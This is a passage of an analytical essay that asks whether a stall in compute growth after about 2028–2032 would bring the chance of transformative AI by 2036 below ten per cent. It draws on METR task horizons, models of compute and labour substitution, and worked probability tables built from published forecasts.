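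The same slope gives an estimate of how fast algorithms have been improving, because any horizon growth that compute does not explain must come from algorithms. The estimate is a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 37. At the top of that range, algorithms would account for most of the progress, and a slowdown in training compute alone would matter much less.

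### The projection from OpenAI's spending

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the computation a dollar buys would keep increasing at its historical pace. The resulting compute projection stays close to the earlier trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly.

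On that path of slower compute growth, AI systems reach 50 per cent success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They reach 80 per cent success on those tasks seven years late, and 50 per cent success on one-week tasks only about two years late.

The delays differ because some milestones are further away than others when compute slows. The proportional rule implies a simple formula:

delay = n × d × (1/k − 1)

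The slowdown delays a milestone by nd(1/k − 1), where n is the number of doublings still needed when the slowdown begins, d is the earlier doubling time, and k is the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one. If the growth rate halves, each remaining doubling takes twice as long. With an earlier doubling time of seven months, a milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months, and one six doublings away by three and a half years. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown are not delayed.

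Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay because more doublings remain. METR found that the 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the 50 per cent horizon but grows at the same rate, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also relies on this finding. In September 2026 the 80 per cent horizon was about three hours and the 50 per cent horizon was more than 16 hours, a gap of at least 2.4 doublings. If a stall cut the growth rate by two-thirds, those extra doublings alone would add more than two and a half years, provided neither horizon had reached the target before the stall began.

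The delays would be longer if the downward bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Larger training runs would then bring smaller and smaller gains, so each milestone would need more compute than the straight line implies. The one-week-task milestone would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

### METR's 2026 measurements

The derivation assumes that the task horizon has grown at a constant rate. METR's updated figures, which Tadepalli uses, make that assumption doubtful. The horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 162 to 223 days), but it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). The longer period includes some of the faster years, so the doubling time before 2023 must have been longer than 196 days.

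Since 2023, horizons have grown about 50 per cent faster than their long-run average on a logarithmic scale. If R&D compute did not speed up by the same proportion, the ratio the rule depends on has changed. The one-off shift to reinforcement learning may have caused the change, in which case the older ratio might return. Or algorithms may have started to improve faster for a given amount of compute, perhaps because AI systems now help with the research, in which case the old ratio would overstate the delay from a slowdown.

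The acceleration also counts against the idea that larger training runs bring steadily smaller gains. If gains had been shrinking and nothing else had changed, the horizon's growth would have slowed while compute grew steadily.

Faster progress before a slowdown also leaves fewer doublings for it to delay. A one-month task takes about 167 working hours, which is 3.4 doublings from a time horizon of 16 hours. AI would reach it late in 2027 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and in the middle of 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. In the projection from OpenAI's spending, compute growth slows from about 2028, so most of the four-year delay it gives for this milestone would disappear. At 80 per cent success, the same task is 5.8 doublings away, and AI would reach it between late 2028 and late 2029. These dates extend the trend beyond the range of METR's original tasks.

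### Whether software progress can outrun compute

A bigger objection to the rule is that algorithms might keep improving even if compute hardly grew. How much this would help depends partly on how fast they improve now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates ranging from threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model.

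If growth in training compute slowed from 4x to 1.5x a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the growth rate of effective compute would fall by about 40 per cent on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress and about 27 per cent on the higher one. If algorithmic progress instead slowed in proportion to compute growth, the fall would be 71 per cent on either estimate.

Past progress doesn't show whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute grew more slowly. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that algorithms had contributed more than training compute to the progress of the previous two years. He thought that a new model trained with the latest algorithms but only as much compute as GPT-4 would not be much worse than o3, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. But developers were also buying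 far more compute for experiments during those years, which may be why algorithms improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10 per cent to final training runs.

Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large models. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate algorithmic progress in pretraining at about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose part of this faster progress even if they had enough compute for experiments.

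#### The case for a compute bottleneck

AI could replace most human researchers and still be short of chips on which to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a formula that combines research compute, K, and research labour, L, into total research effort, R:

R = [w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

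L includes both people and AI systems, and w is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and L can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either one holds back research.

With equal weights and one unit each of labour and compute, research effort is 1. Multiplying labour by a hundred while compute stays fixed raises research effort to about 30 if σ is 2, but only to 1.98 if σ is 0.5. In the second case, no amount of labour could raise research effort above 2, so a developer with millions of AI researchers would make little more progress than one with a hundred times its present staff.

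To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their simpler version gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. Their other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because larger models need larger experiments. It gives a σ of about −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and staff almost perfect complements.

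The data are too weak to decide between the versions. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this ratio on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The two sources may define the categories differently, but an error in the assumed ratio could badly distort the second version, because fixing the ratio in effect treats the number of frontier experiments as constant.

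Even if the second version is right, it supports the proportional rule less than it seems to. It measures the number of experiments as research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If a stall slowed both equally, a developer could run as many frontier experiments as before. It could run more if it trained models of the same size for longer and used its additional chips for research. In this version, AI labour would still add little, but slower compute growth alone would not reduce the number of useful experiments.

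Forecasters have mostly chosen values between the two estimates. The AI Futures modellers' median corresponds to a σ of about 0.87, according to Thomas Kwa's note for METR. Kwa's own model uses 1, the borderline between complements and substitutes. He says the choice makes little difference to his results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. The choice would matter more if compute growth stalled, because AI labour could keep growing through better software while the supply of chips fell behind.

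#### The case for substitution by AI labour

More efficient software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, asks whether this could make progress accelerate with no additional compute or human staff. In his model, two returns must both exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth in AI research output per unit of compute ÷ growth in research input

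capability return = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in research input]

σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. If AI became more efficient but could not do additional tasks, the remaining human work would delay everything else. If AI could do more tasks without becoming more efficient, developers would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

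Tadepalli estimates the first return at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is barely above the threshold because AI efficiency has been growing at about the same rate as staff numbers at the leading companies. He estimates the second return at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's horizons and task lengths. These imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

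In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, both returns exceed 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover published estimates that differ by up to a factor of ten.

Whether the smaller return is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference to the effect of a stall. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r−1), where r is the smaller return. With each doubling, progress slows by less than 1 per cent if r is 0.99, the median in the simulations, and by 13 per cent if r is 0.8. Progress could therefore continue for years on a fixed supply of chips without ever becoming an explosion.

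However, this model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments and training, and says that either could prevent an acceleration. His results therefore support the view that AI labour can replace human labour, but they do not show that it can replace experiments, which is what Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid that question by estimating the whole feedback at once. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes when model capability rises by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate without growth in compute or human labour, productivity would have to rise by at least 15 per cent per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest that it has risen by about 9 per cent per point since developers introduced coding agents. This rate has been increasing,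 and both percentages come from rough calculations.

If the return were still below 15 per cent when compute stalled, algorithmic progress would slow instead of sustaining itself. Revenue from better systems could pay for more chips, but this would help little if a physical limit on the supply of chips or electricity had caused the stall.

#### An estimate from the AI Futures modellers

The AI Futures modellers estimate that AI research depends partly on compute. Based on interviews and surveys, they judge that ten times as much compute for experiments multiplies research effort by about 2.5. They think a hundred times as many coders would only double it, and a hundredfold increase in all research labour might triple it.

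Compute for experiments has been growing about threefold a year, and the research workforce about twofold. The modellers expect annual growth to fall to about 2 times for compute and 1.5 times for the workforce by 2030 if AGI has not arrived. On these figures, compute for experiments accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort, so if that compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 30 per cent of its normal pace.

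A halt in compute growth would stop the growth of training runs, which contributes roughly half of AI progress. The other half would slow gradually, averaging about half its normal pace over the first 12 years. Capability would therefore advance at about a quarter of its former speed over that period.

This estimate leaves out automation, which would reduce the dependence on compute at first. But in the full model, additional coding labour can never multiply research effort by more than about 15, so a shortage of compute eventually becomes the main constraint.

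In simulations with the full model, stopping compute growth earlier delays the automated coder much more. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030. If all growth in training and experiment compute stops at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, about a year late, but the step from automated coder to superintelligence then takes about four years instead of 16 months.

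### The lag between compute and capability

Capability growth would slow some time after compute growth did. Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, guesses that the lag is two to three years and refers to a fuller discussion. That discussion is very probably a comment under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that gives the same lag and the reasons for it.

Vladimir Nesov argued that growth in training compute would drop from about 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times once funding stopped rising, so repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also forecasts slower growth, partly because larger projects take longer. The comment also predicts that compute growth will probably slow, but that if it slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

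One reason is that developers need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, so at any moment they are still learning to use the compute they have. Another is that research on a fixed supply of compute reaches diminishing returns only gradually. Companies that expand more slowly can also make better use of their existing staff and chips. The comment's low-confidence estimate is that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if developers stopped adding both compute and staff.

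Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's second equation gives a similar answer. After a halt in compute for experiments, it implies:

years until algorithmic progress halves = 1 ÷ (λ × earlier growth rate of E)

AI Futures estimates that ten times the compute yields 2.5 times the research effort, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. If E had been tripling every year (a logarithmic growth rate of 1.1) and then stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about 2.3 years. In a stall, E would still grow, so the decline would be slower. If its growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the rate of algorithmic progress would take about four and a half years to halve.

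That weakens the projection from OpenAI's spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore the transition to the new steady state because they expect half the adjustment to take only months at the present rate of compute growth, and only slightly longer in a slowdown. This is plausible if λ is near 1 and the slowdown is mild. If λ is 0.4 and the stall is severe, the transition would last for much of 2031 to 2036, and the proportional rule would overstate the delay.

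The table shows how much the lag and the dispute about software could matter. It starts from an 80 per cent horizon of three hours in September 2026, which doubles every seven months until the end of 2030. After that, R&D compute grows 1.5 times a year instead of 3.3 times. Algorithms account for 46 per cent of horizon growth before the stall, the share that Tadepalli takes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work.

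| Algorithmic progress from 2031 | AI completes one-year tasks, at 80 per cent success | AI completes ten-year tasks, at 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| No stall in compute | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| Continues at its earlier pace despite the stall | Late 2032 | Late 2035 |
| Slows gradually, with λ at 0.4 | Early 2033 | Late 2037 |
| Slows at once, in proportion to compute | Mid-2034 | Early 2040 |

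For one-year tasks, the delay ranges from about eight months to a little over two years, and AI completes them before 2036 in every case. For ten-year tasks, the delay ranges from less than two years to six, and whether AI completes them before 2036 depends on how fast algorithms improve. A stall therefore has its largest effect on milestones that are still several doublings away when it begins. All these dates would be earlier if AI labour sped up research, and later if larger training runs had diminishing returns.

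The pace before the stall matters just as much. If the horizon doubled every four months, as it has recently, AI would complete one-year tasks with 80 per cent success in late 2029 and ten-year tasks around the end of 2030, so a stall in 2031 would delay neither.

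## When a stall is enough to bring the probability below ten per cent

A stall cannot undo anything AI has achieved before it begins. It can therefore change only part of a forecast for 2036:

P(TAI by 2036) = P(by 2030) + [1 − P(by 2030)] × P(in 2031–2036, if not by 2030)

A stall after 2030 affects only the last factor, which is the chance that TAI arrives by 2036 if it has not arrived by the end of 2030. If a forecaster gives TAI more than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the total for 2036 stays above 10 per cent even if compute stops growing. If the chance by 2030 is 5 per cent, the stall would have to hold the last factor below 5.3 per cent to bring the total below 10 per cent. If the chance by 2030 is 8 per cent, the last factor would have to be below 2.2 per cent.

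### Which forecasts a stall could change

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, five based on models and five on judgement. The judgement-based forecasts gave a chance of 12 to 29 per cent by 2030, so a later stall could not bring them below 10 per cent. Four of the models reached 10 per cent only in 2042 or later, so they were already below it for 2036 without a stall. The fifth, Cotra's model based on biological anchors, gave 8 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2031. A stall after 2030 could therefore have brought at most one of the ten forecasts below 10 per cent for 2036, although Epoch AI had to interpolate some of the dates.

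80,000 Hours finds that every group of experts has since shortened its estimates dramatically, and considers it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project judges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its *AI 2027* scenario. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. According to 80,000 Hours, the group expects AI that outperforms human experts to follow one to three years later, which would be by mid-2030.

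Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. An automated coder is not yet TAI, but if even one in six of those cases led to TAI before the end of 2030, a later stall could not bring his forecast for TAI below ten per cent.

Older forecasts gave some probability to years that have now passed. In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gave TAI a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2036. According to Epoch AI's review, the first 10 percentage points fall by 2026. Removing them and scaling up the rest gives about 6 per cent by 2030 and 28 per cent by 2036. A stall could bring the 2036 figure below 10 per cent only by cutting the chance that TAI arrives in 2031–2036, if it hasn't by 2030, from about 24 per cent to less than 5.

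### A worked example

How much a stall reduces the chance of TAI in 2031–2036 depends on how much effective compute TAI needs. The illustration below assumes that TAI arrives as soon as effective compute reaches that level. It leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which would weaken the effect of a stall.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, a scale that Epoch AI considers feasible, and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2023. Effective compute in 2030 is then 2 × 10²⁹ × 3⁷, or about 10^32.6 FLOP. The table shows three ways it could grow after that. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, to about 1.4 times a year.

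| Path after 2030 | Growth in effective compute per year | Total growth by 2036 | Effective compute in 2036, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | 12 times | 3 million times | 10^39.1 |
| Stall, algorithms unaffected | 4.5 times | 8,300 times | 10^36.6 |
| Stall, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.1 times | 78 times | 10^34.5 |

In the last case, six years of stall produce as much growth as about 21 months at the earlier pace. If algorithmic progress slows gradually, which seems more likely, the result lies between the two stall rows.

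Now suppose that a forecaster's compute requirement follows a normal distribution over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that TAI needs no more than 10^x FLOP is then

P = Φ((x − m) / 3)

where m is the median exponent and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 10 per cent when x is 1.28 standard deviations, or about 3.8 orders of magnitude, below the median. Adding 3.8 to the exponents for 2036 gives the medians at which each path yields exactly 10 per cent: 43.0 without a stall, 40.4 with a stall that leaves algorithms unaffected, and 38.4 with a stall that slows them in proportion.

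A stall therefore brings the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from above ten per cent to below it for forecasters whose median lies between 10^38.4 and 10^43 FLOP, or between 10^40.4 and 10^43 FLOP if algorithms keep improving at their old pace. The probability stays above ten per cent despite the stall if the median is lower, and is below ten per cent even without a stall if the median is higher.

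These requirements are very large. Cotra's 2020 report estimated that all the computation performed over the course of evolution came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is near the middle of the range. Anyone whose estimate falls in the range must also give TAI less than a 3 per cent chance of arriving by 2030.

Other estimates are far lower. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, wrote in 2023 that his median was about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Davidson's median for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 10^34.6 FLOP with 2023 algorithms if they improved threefold each year. The table uses a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude for every median.

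| Median requirement, in FLOP | By 2030 | By 2036, no stall | By 2036, stall, algorithms unaffected | By 2036, stall, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² (Barnett) | 58% | 99% | 94% | 80% |
| 10^34.6 (Davidson) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 10³⁸ | 4% | 65% | 32% | 12% |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra's figure for evolution) | 0.3% | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| 10⁴⁴ | under 0.1% | 5% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

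With Barnett's or Davidson's median, the stall lowers the probability considerably but leaves it well above ten per cent. If the median is below about 10^36.5, no stall after 2030 could bring the forecast below ten per cent, because the probability of transformative AI by 2030 would already exceed that.

Barnett's own forecast differs from the percentages in the first row because he counted TAI as having arrived only when its effects were visible, for instance when world output rose 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. He expected training, testing and deployment to take roughly two to five years, and also allowed for regulation and for errors in the model. His overall median was about 20 years away. But delays alone do not bring the probability in a stall below ten per cent. If TAI arrived four years after enough compute became available, the probability by 2036 under his median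 requirement would still be 66 per cent in a stall that slowed algorithmic progress in proportion.

#### How the assumptions affect the range

Changing the standard deviation moves the range but not its width. With a standard deviation of 2, a stall that slows algorithms in proportion brings the probability below ten per cent for medians between 10^37.1 and 10^41.7. With a standard deviation of 5, the range is 10^40.9 to 10^45.5. Both ranges span about 4.6 orders of magnitude, which is how much the stall reduces effective compute by 2036. If the largest training run in 2030 were ten times smaller than assumed, both ends of the range would fall by one order of magnitude.

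The assumption about what happens without a stall matters more. If computing grew fourfold a year from 2030, the largest training run would reach about 8 × 10³² FLOP in 2036. Epoch AI estimates that delays within the computation would limit runs on modern hardware to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. Each training step can start only after the previous one finishes, and processing more data at once helps only up to a point. Developers could exceed this limit with faster networks or new ways of connecting chips, but six more years of fourfold growth would be a generous assumption even if chips and electricity were plentiful.

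A more realistic comparison is with the gradual slowdown that many forecasters already expect. If compute doubled each year after 2030 and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, effective compute would reach about 10^35.9 FLOP in 2036. A stall would then be needed to bring the probability below ten per cent only for medians between 10^38.4 and 10^39.7. For most of the original range, the milder slowdown alone would be enough.

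### If TAI has not arrived

So far, the example has used each forecaster's whole distribution, including requirements that developers have already met. Extending the assumed trend backwards gives a largest training run of about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. Three years of algorithmic progress raise that to about 10^28.3 FLOP of effective compute. Since TAI has not arrived, the requirement must be higher than that.

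This makes little difference today. With Barnett's median, it rules out about 11 per cent of the distribution. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 falls from 58 to 53 per cent, and the chance by 2036, in a stall that slows algorithmic progress in proportion, falls from 80 to 78 per cent. For medians of 10^38.4 or more, it rules out less than 0.1 per cent of the distribution, so the range of medians for which a stall brings the probability below ten per cent does not change.

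If TAI has not arrived by the end of 2030, forecasters can rule out every requirement up to 10^32.6. With Barnett's median, the chance of TAI by 2036 would then be about 98 per cent without a stall and 52 per cent with a stall that also slowed algorithmic progress in proportion. With Davidson's median, it would be 91 per cent without the stall and 32 per cent with it. The range in which the stall brings the probability below ten per cent would begin at 10^37.8 instead of 10^38.4. The claim that a slowdown would make TAI by 2036 unlikely is more plausible as a statement about what to think in 2030 if TAI has not arrived, but even then it holds only for people who expect a very high requirement.

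Cotra's original model, in her 2020 report, gave a 7.7 per cent chance that a developer could afford the necessary training run by 2030 and a 17.4 per cent chance by 2036. If no such run was affordable by 2030, the chance that one would be by 2036 was therefore just over 10 per cent. A stall would reduce the growth of effective compute over those six years to about two-thirds of what she assumed, on a logarithmic scale. If the probability is spread evenly over that growth, her total for 2036 falls to about 14 per cent, and the chance given no affordable run by 2030 falls from just over 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

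The result can also be stated without assuming a normal distribution. If a stall slows algorithmic progress in proportion, effective compute still grows 78-fold in the six years after 2030. Such a stall therefore brings the probability of TAI by 2036 below 10 per cent only if forecasters in 2030 put less than a 10 per cent chance on TAI needing at most 78 times as much effective compute as is available then. If they spread their probability evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude, that chance would be 19 per cent. It would fall to about 10 per cent only if they spread it evenly over every order of magnitude up to 10⁵² FLOP, which Epoch AI's review gives as the upper end of Cotra's estimates for evolution.

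How much a stall lowered the forecast would depend on what AI could do by 2030. If it could already do most research tasks, forecasters would have reason to think the remaining gap to TAI was small, and the probability of TAI by 2036 would stay high even with a stall. If it still failed at long or poorly defined projects despite a hundredfold increase in training compute, they would have reason to think the gap was larger than they had estimated, and a stall might bring the probability below ten per cent.

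Some models treat the absence of TAI differently. Davidson's semi-informative priors, also in Epoch AI's review, treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials after n failures is

P = k / (n + k + 1)

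Under Laplace's rule, one trial a year since 1956 would mean 75 failures by the end of 2030 and a 7 per cent chance of success in the following six years. Davidson considers the rule far too optimistic about the first trial and adjusts it. A stall would lower the probability if trials were counted by the amount of compute used, because there would be fewer of them before 2036, but not if they were counted by calendar year.

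In most forecasts, a stall moves probability to later years but does not make TAI less likely eventually. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecast could become less certain if its expected dates moved later, partly because compute and the workforce would then grow more slowly, spreading the probability over a longer period. A forecast can therefore put the chance of TAI by 2036 below ten per cent and still give it a high chance of arriving in the 2040s.

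### A stall that begins in 2028 or 2032

80,000 Hours expects that between 2028 and 2032, either progress will slow or AI will overcome the limits on compute and researchers. The table applies the worked example's assumptions to stalls beginning in 2028 and 2032. The middle columns show the ranges of median requirements for which the stall is enough to bring the probability below ten per cent. The last column covers the case in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

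| Start of the stall | Decisive range, algorithms slow in proportion | Decisive range, algorithms unaffected | Chance by 2036 with Barnett's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10^36.9 to 10^43 | 10^39.6 to 10^43 | 63% |
| 2030 | 10^38.4 to 10^43 | 10^40.4 to 10^43 | 80% |
| 2032 | 10^39.9 to 10^43 | 10^41.3 to 10^43 | 91% |

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computing growth, each year the stall is delayed multiplies the effective compute available in 2036 by nearly six. A stall that begins in 2028 is therefore enough to bring the probability below ten per cent across a range of median compute requirements spanning about six orders of magnitude, but the range shrinks to only about three if the stall begins in 2032.

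An early stall also removes some probability that a later one cannot. With Barnett's median, a stall beginning in 2028 reduces the chance of TAI by 2030 from 58 to 38 per cent. But 31 per cent of his distribution lies below the effective compute available in 2028, so the forecast for 2036 still cannot fall below ten per cent. With Davidson's median, that share is about 9 per cent, and another six or seven years of slow growth in compute would be more than enough to raise the total above ten per cent.

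The relevant date is when training compute stalls, which may be several years after chip production does. A stall in chip sales in 2030 could therefore have an effect closer to the 2032 case than the 2030 one. The 2028 case would require chip production to stall almost immediately, or developers to stop expanding their training runs while the chip supply was still growing.

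## Whether anything else brings the forecasts below ten per cent

The third premise is that only a stall would push the chance of TAI by 2036 below ten per cent. The closest published view is Thomas Kwa's. In his research note for METR, he says he thinks that on any sensible model AI will surpass human researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed".

That claim is weaker than the premise because it includes deliberate restraint as a separate way for the forecast to fail. Kwa's wall would also require more than a shortage of chips. Growth in compute and human labour would both have to slow around 2030, the search for a better architecture would have to fail, and AI companies would have to run out of new ways to turn resources into performance. He doubts that they will run out. They have already found four (larger pretraining runs, training on human feedback,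 reinforcement learning for agents, and letting models think for longer), and he thinks one or two more could keep progress going.

Kwa's model already includes mild versions of two of these conditions. Growth in compute slows gradually, and the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10 per cent a year. The model's median date for near-full automation of AI research is still 2032.

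### Kwa's sensitivity tests

Kwa tested each parameter by fixing it at different values while the others varied over their usual ranges. Two parameters moved the date much more than the rest. The first is the slowness of automation, which sets how much effective compute must grow to raise the automated share of AI research from 50 to 73 per cent. Kwa's range is 1.5 to 4.2, which means growth of 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The median date stays before 2036 unless slowness exceeds 3.6, or 37-fold growth. The second is β, which measures how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Its range is 0.3 to 1, and even at 0.9 the median date is 2034.

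Kwa concludes that the date would move past 2036 only if automation were slow and diminishing returns were also steep. Judging by his figures, very slow automation seems to be enough on its own, because slowness above 3.6 moves the median past 2036 even when β takes its usual range of values. If his distribution for slowness is symmetric, about a tenth of it lies above 3.6.

These tests also concern the median, and a median of 2036 still means a 50 per cent chance by then. To get the chance below ten per cent, a forecaster would need much more pessimistic values or a reason to distrust the model. Kwa has said that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's output.

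### A much higher compute requirement

Slow automation amounts to a high compute requirement. Reaching 99 per cent automation takes about a thousand times as much effective compute as reaching 50 per cent if the slowness is 1.5, and about 15 million times as much if it is 3.6. A forecaster can therefore accept every equation in the model, let compute keep growing, and still get a late date by raising only the slowness.

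Without any slowdown, the forecast in the previous section's worked example fell below ten per cent only when the median requirement was above 10⁴³ FLOP, nearly 15 orders of magnitude more than the effective compute of 2026. Kwa estimates that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. Starting from a quarter, and with the slowest automation in his range, reaching 99 per cent would take about 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute. TAI may need more than automated AI research, but a forecaster who sets the median above 10⁴³ FLOP would have to explain why it needs so much more.

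Data from inside the companies is also weak evidence against very slow automation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, given this increase, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. At the start of the year, he had assumed a factor between 1.33 and 2 in his model. The inference holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

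### Work that is hard to check

A more common objection is that AI will master tasks with clear answers and remain poor at the rest. 80,000 Hours considers this the best case against impressive progress by 2030. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Long, ill-defined projects don't provide one, and the training data contain few examples of them. Yet such projects are a large part of most knowledge jobs. If coding is half of a software engineer's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the engineer's total output only roughly doubles.

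The gap between work that is easy to check and work that needs original thought is already wide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50 per cent chance of completing software engineering tasks that take people years or decades, provided the results are easy and cheap to check and the work needs little original thought. The same post puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent. This is almost double its previous estimate, but it still implies that AI will probably be unable to do some of the research by then.

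80,000 Hours replies that AI is improving at messy work too, though from a lower base. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite. Training on checkable problems seems to teach some general skills, since OpenAI's o1 became better at legal reasoning without any apparent training in it. AI can also grade work without an answer key, because judging a strategy is easier than devising one. Small gains in reliability can also have sudden effects. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 12 per cent of the time, but raising its reliability on each step to 99 per cent raises its completion rate to about 82 per cent.

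Whether the objection puts TAI after 2036 depends much more on AI's rate of improvement than on its starting point. If AI could handle only one minute of messy work today, but that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours by mid-2036. If AI could already handle an hour, but the horizon doubled only once a year, it would get there more than a year later. METR's result is relevant because it concerns the rate, but its tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and progress may be slower in work such as running a company or a laboratory.

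#### Continual learning

Unlike people, current AI models do not lastingly learn from the work they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom 80,000 Hours cites, argues that AI will not learn most jobs without continual learning and much greater learning efficiency, which he thinks require some larger breakthrough. 80,000 Hours replies that more pretraining and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) might be enough.

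Suppose Patel is right that a breakthrough is necessary. 80,000 Hours counts about one advance every ten years on the scale of deep learning or the transformer, the design behind current language models. If such advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 63 per cent. A forecaster who puts TAI by 2036 below ten per cent would then have to believe that such an advance has less than about a one-in-six chance of supplying what is missing in time. That view is defensible, since neither of the earlier advances solved this problem, but it does not follow from the need for a breakthrough alone.

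Other versions of the objection concern data from the physical world. Innovation may depend on learning by doing throughout the economy, which would require robots, or AI may need years of real experience that no amount of computation can shorten. All of these obstacles can remain while compute keeps growing. They are inconsistent with the compute-based models, in which enough effective compute eventually produces any ability.

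However, a forecaster would have to be very confident in one of these objections. 80,000 Hours gives transformative AI (TAI) roughly a 70 per cent chance before 2036 if there is no major pause. A forecaster who accepts that figure if the objections are wrong, and gives TAI no chance if they are right, must be at least 86 per cent sure they are right to get below ten per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the obstacles could delay AGI into the late 2030s but seem surmountable in the end.

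If AI remained poor at messy work, growth in computing might stall as a result. In a scenario 80,000 Hours describes, AI automates the checkable tasks, then revenue stops growing, free models catch up, profit margins fall and investment slows. Someone looking back from 2036 would see both a stall and no TAI, and could wrongly conclude that the stall had prevented TAI.

### Erdil's extrapolation of revenue

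In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, former Epoch AI researcher Erdil (2025) doubts that impressive benchmark results show how close AI is to doing most work, and extrapolates revenue instead. Erdil sets the target at the wages of everyone whose job can be done remotely. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and remote-capable jobs account for 46 per cent of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil scales this up to about $20 trillion for the world, allowing for countries where fewer jobs can be done remotely.

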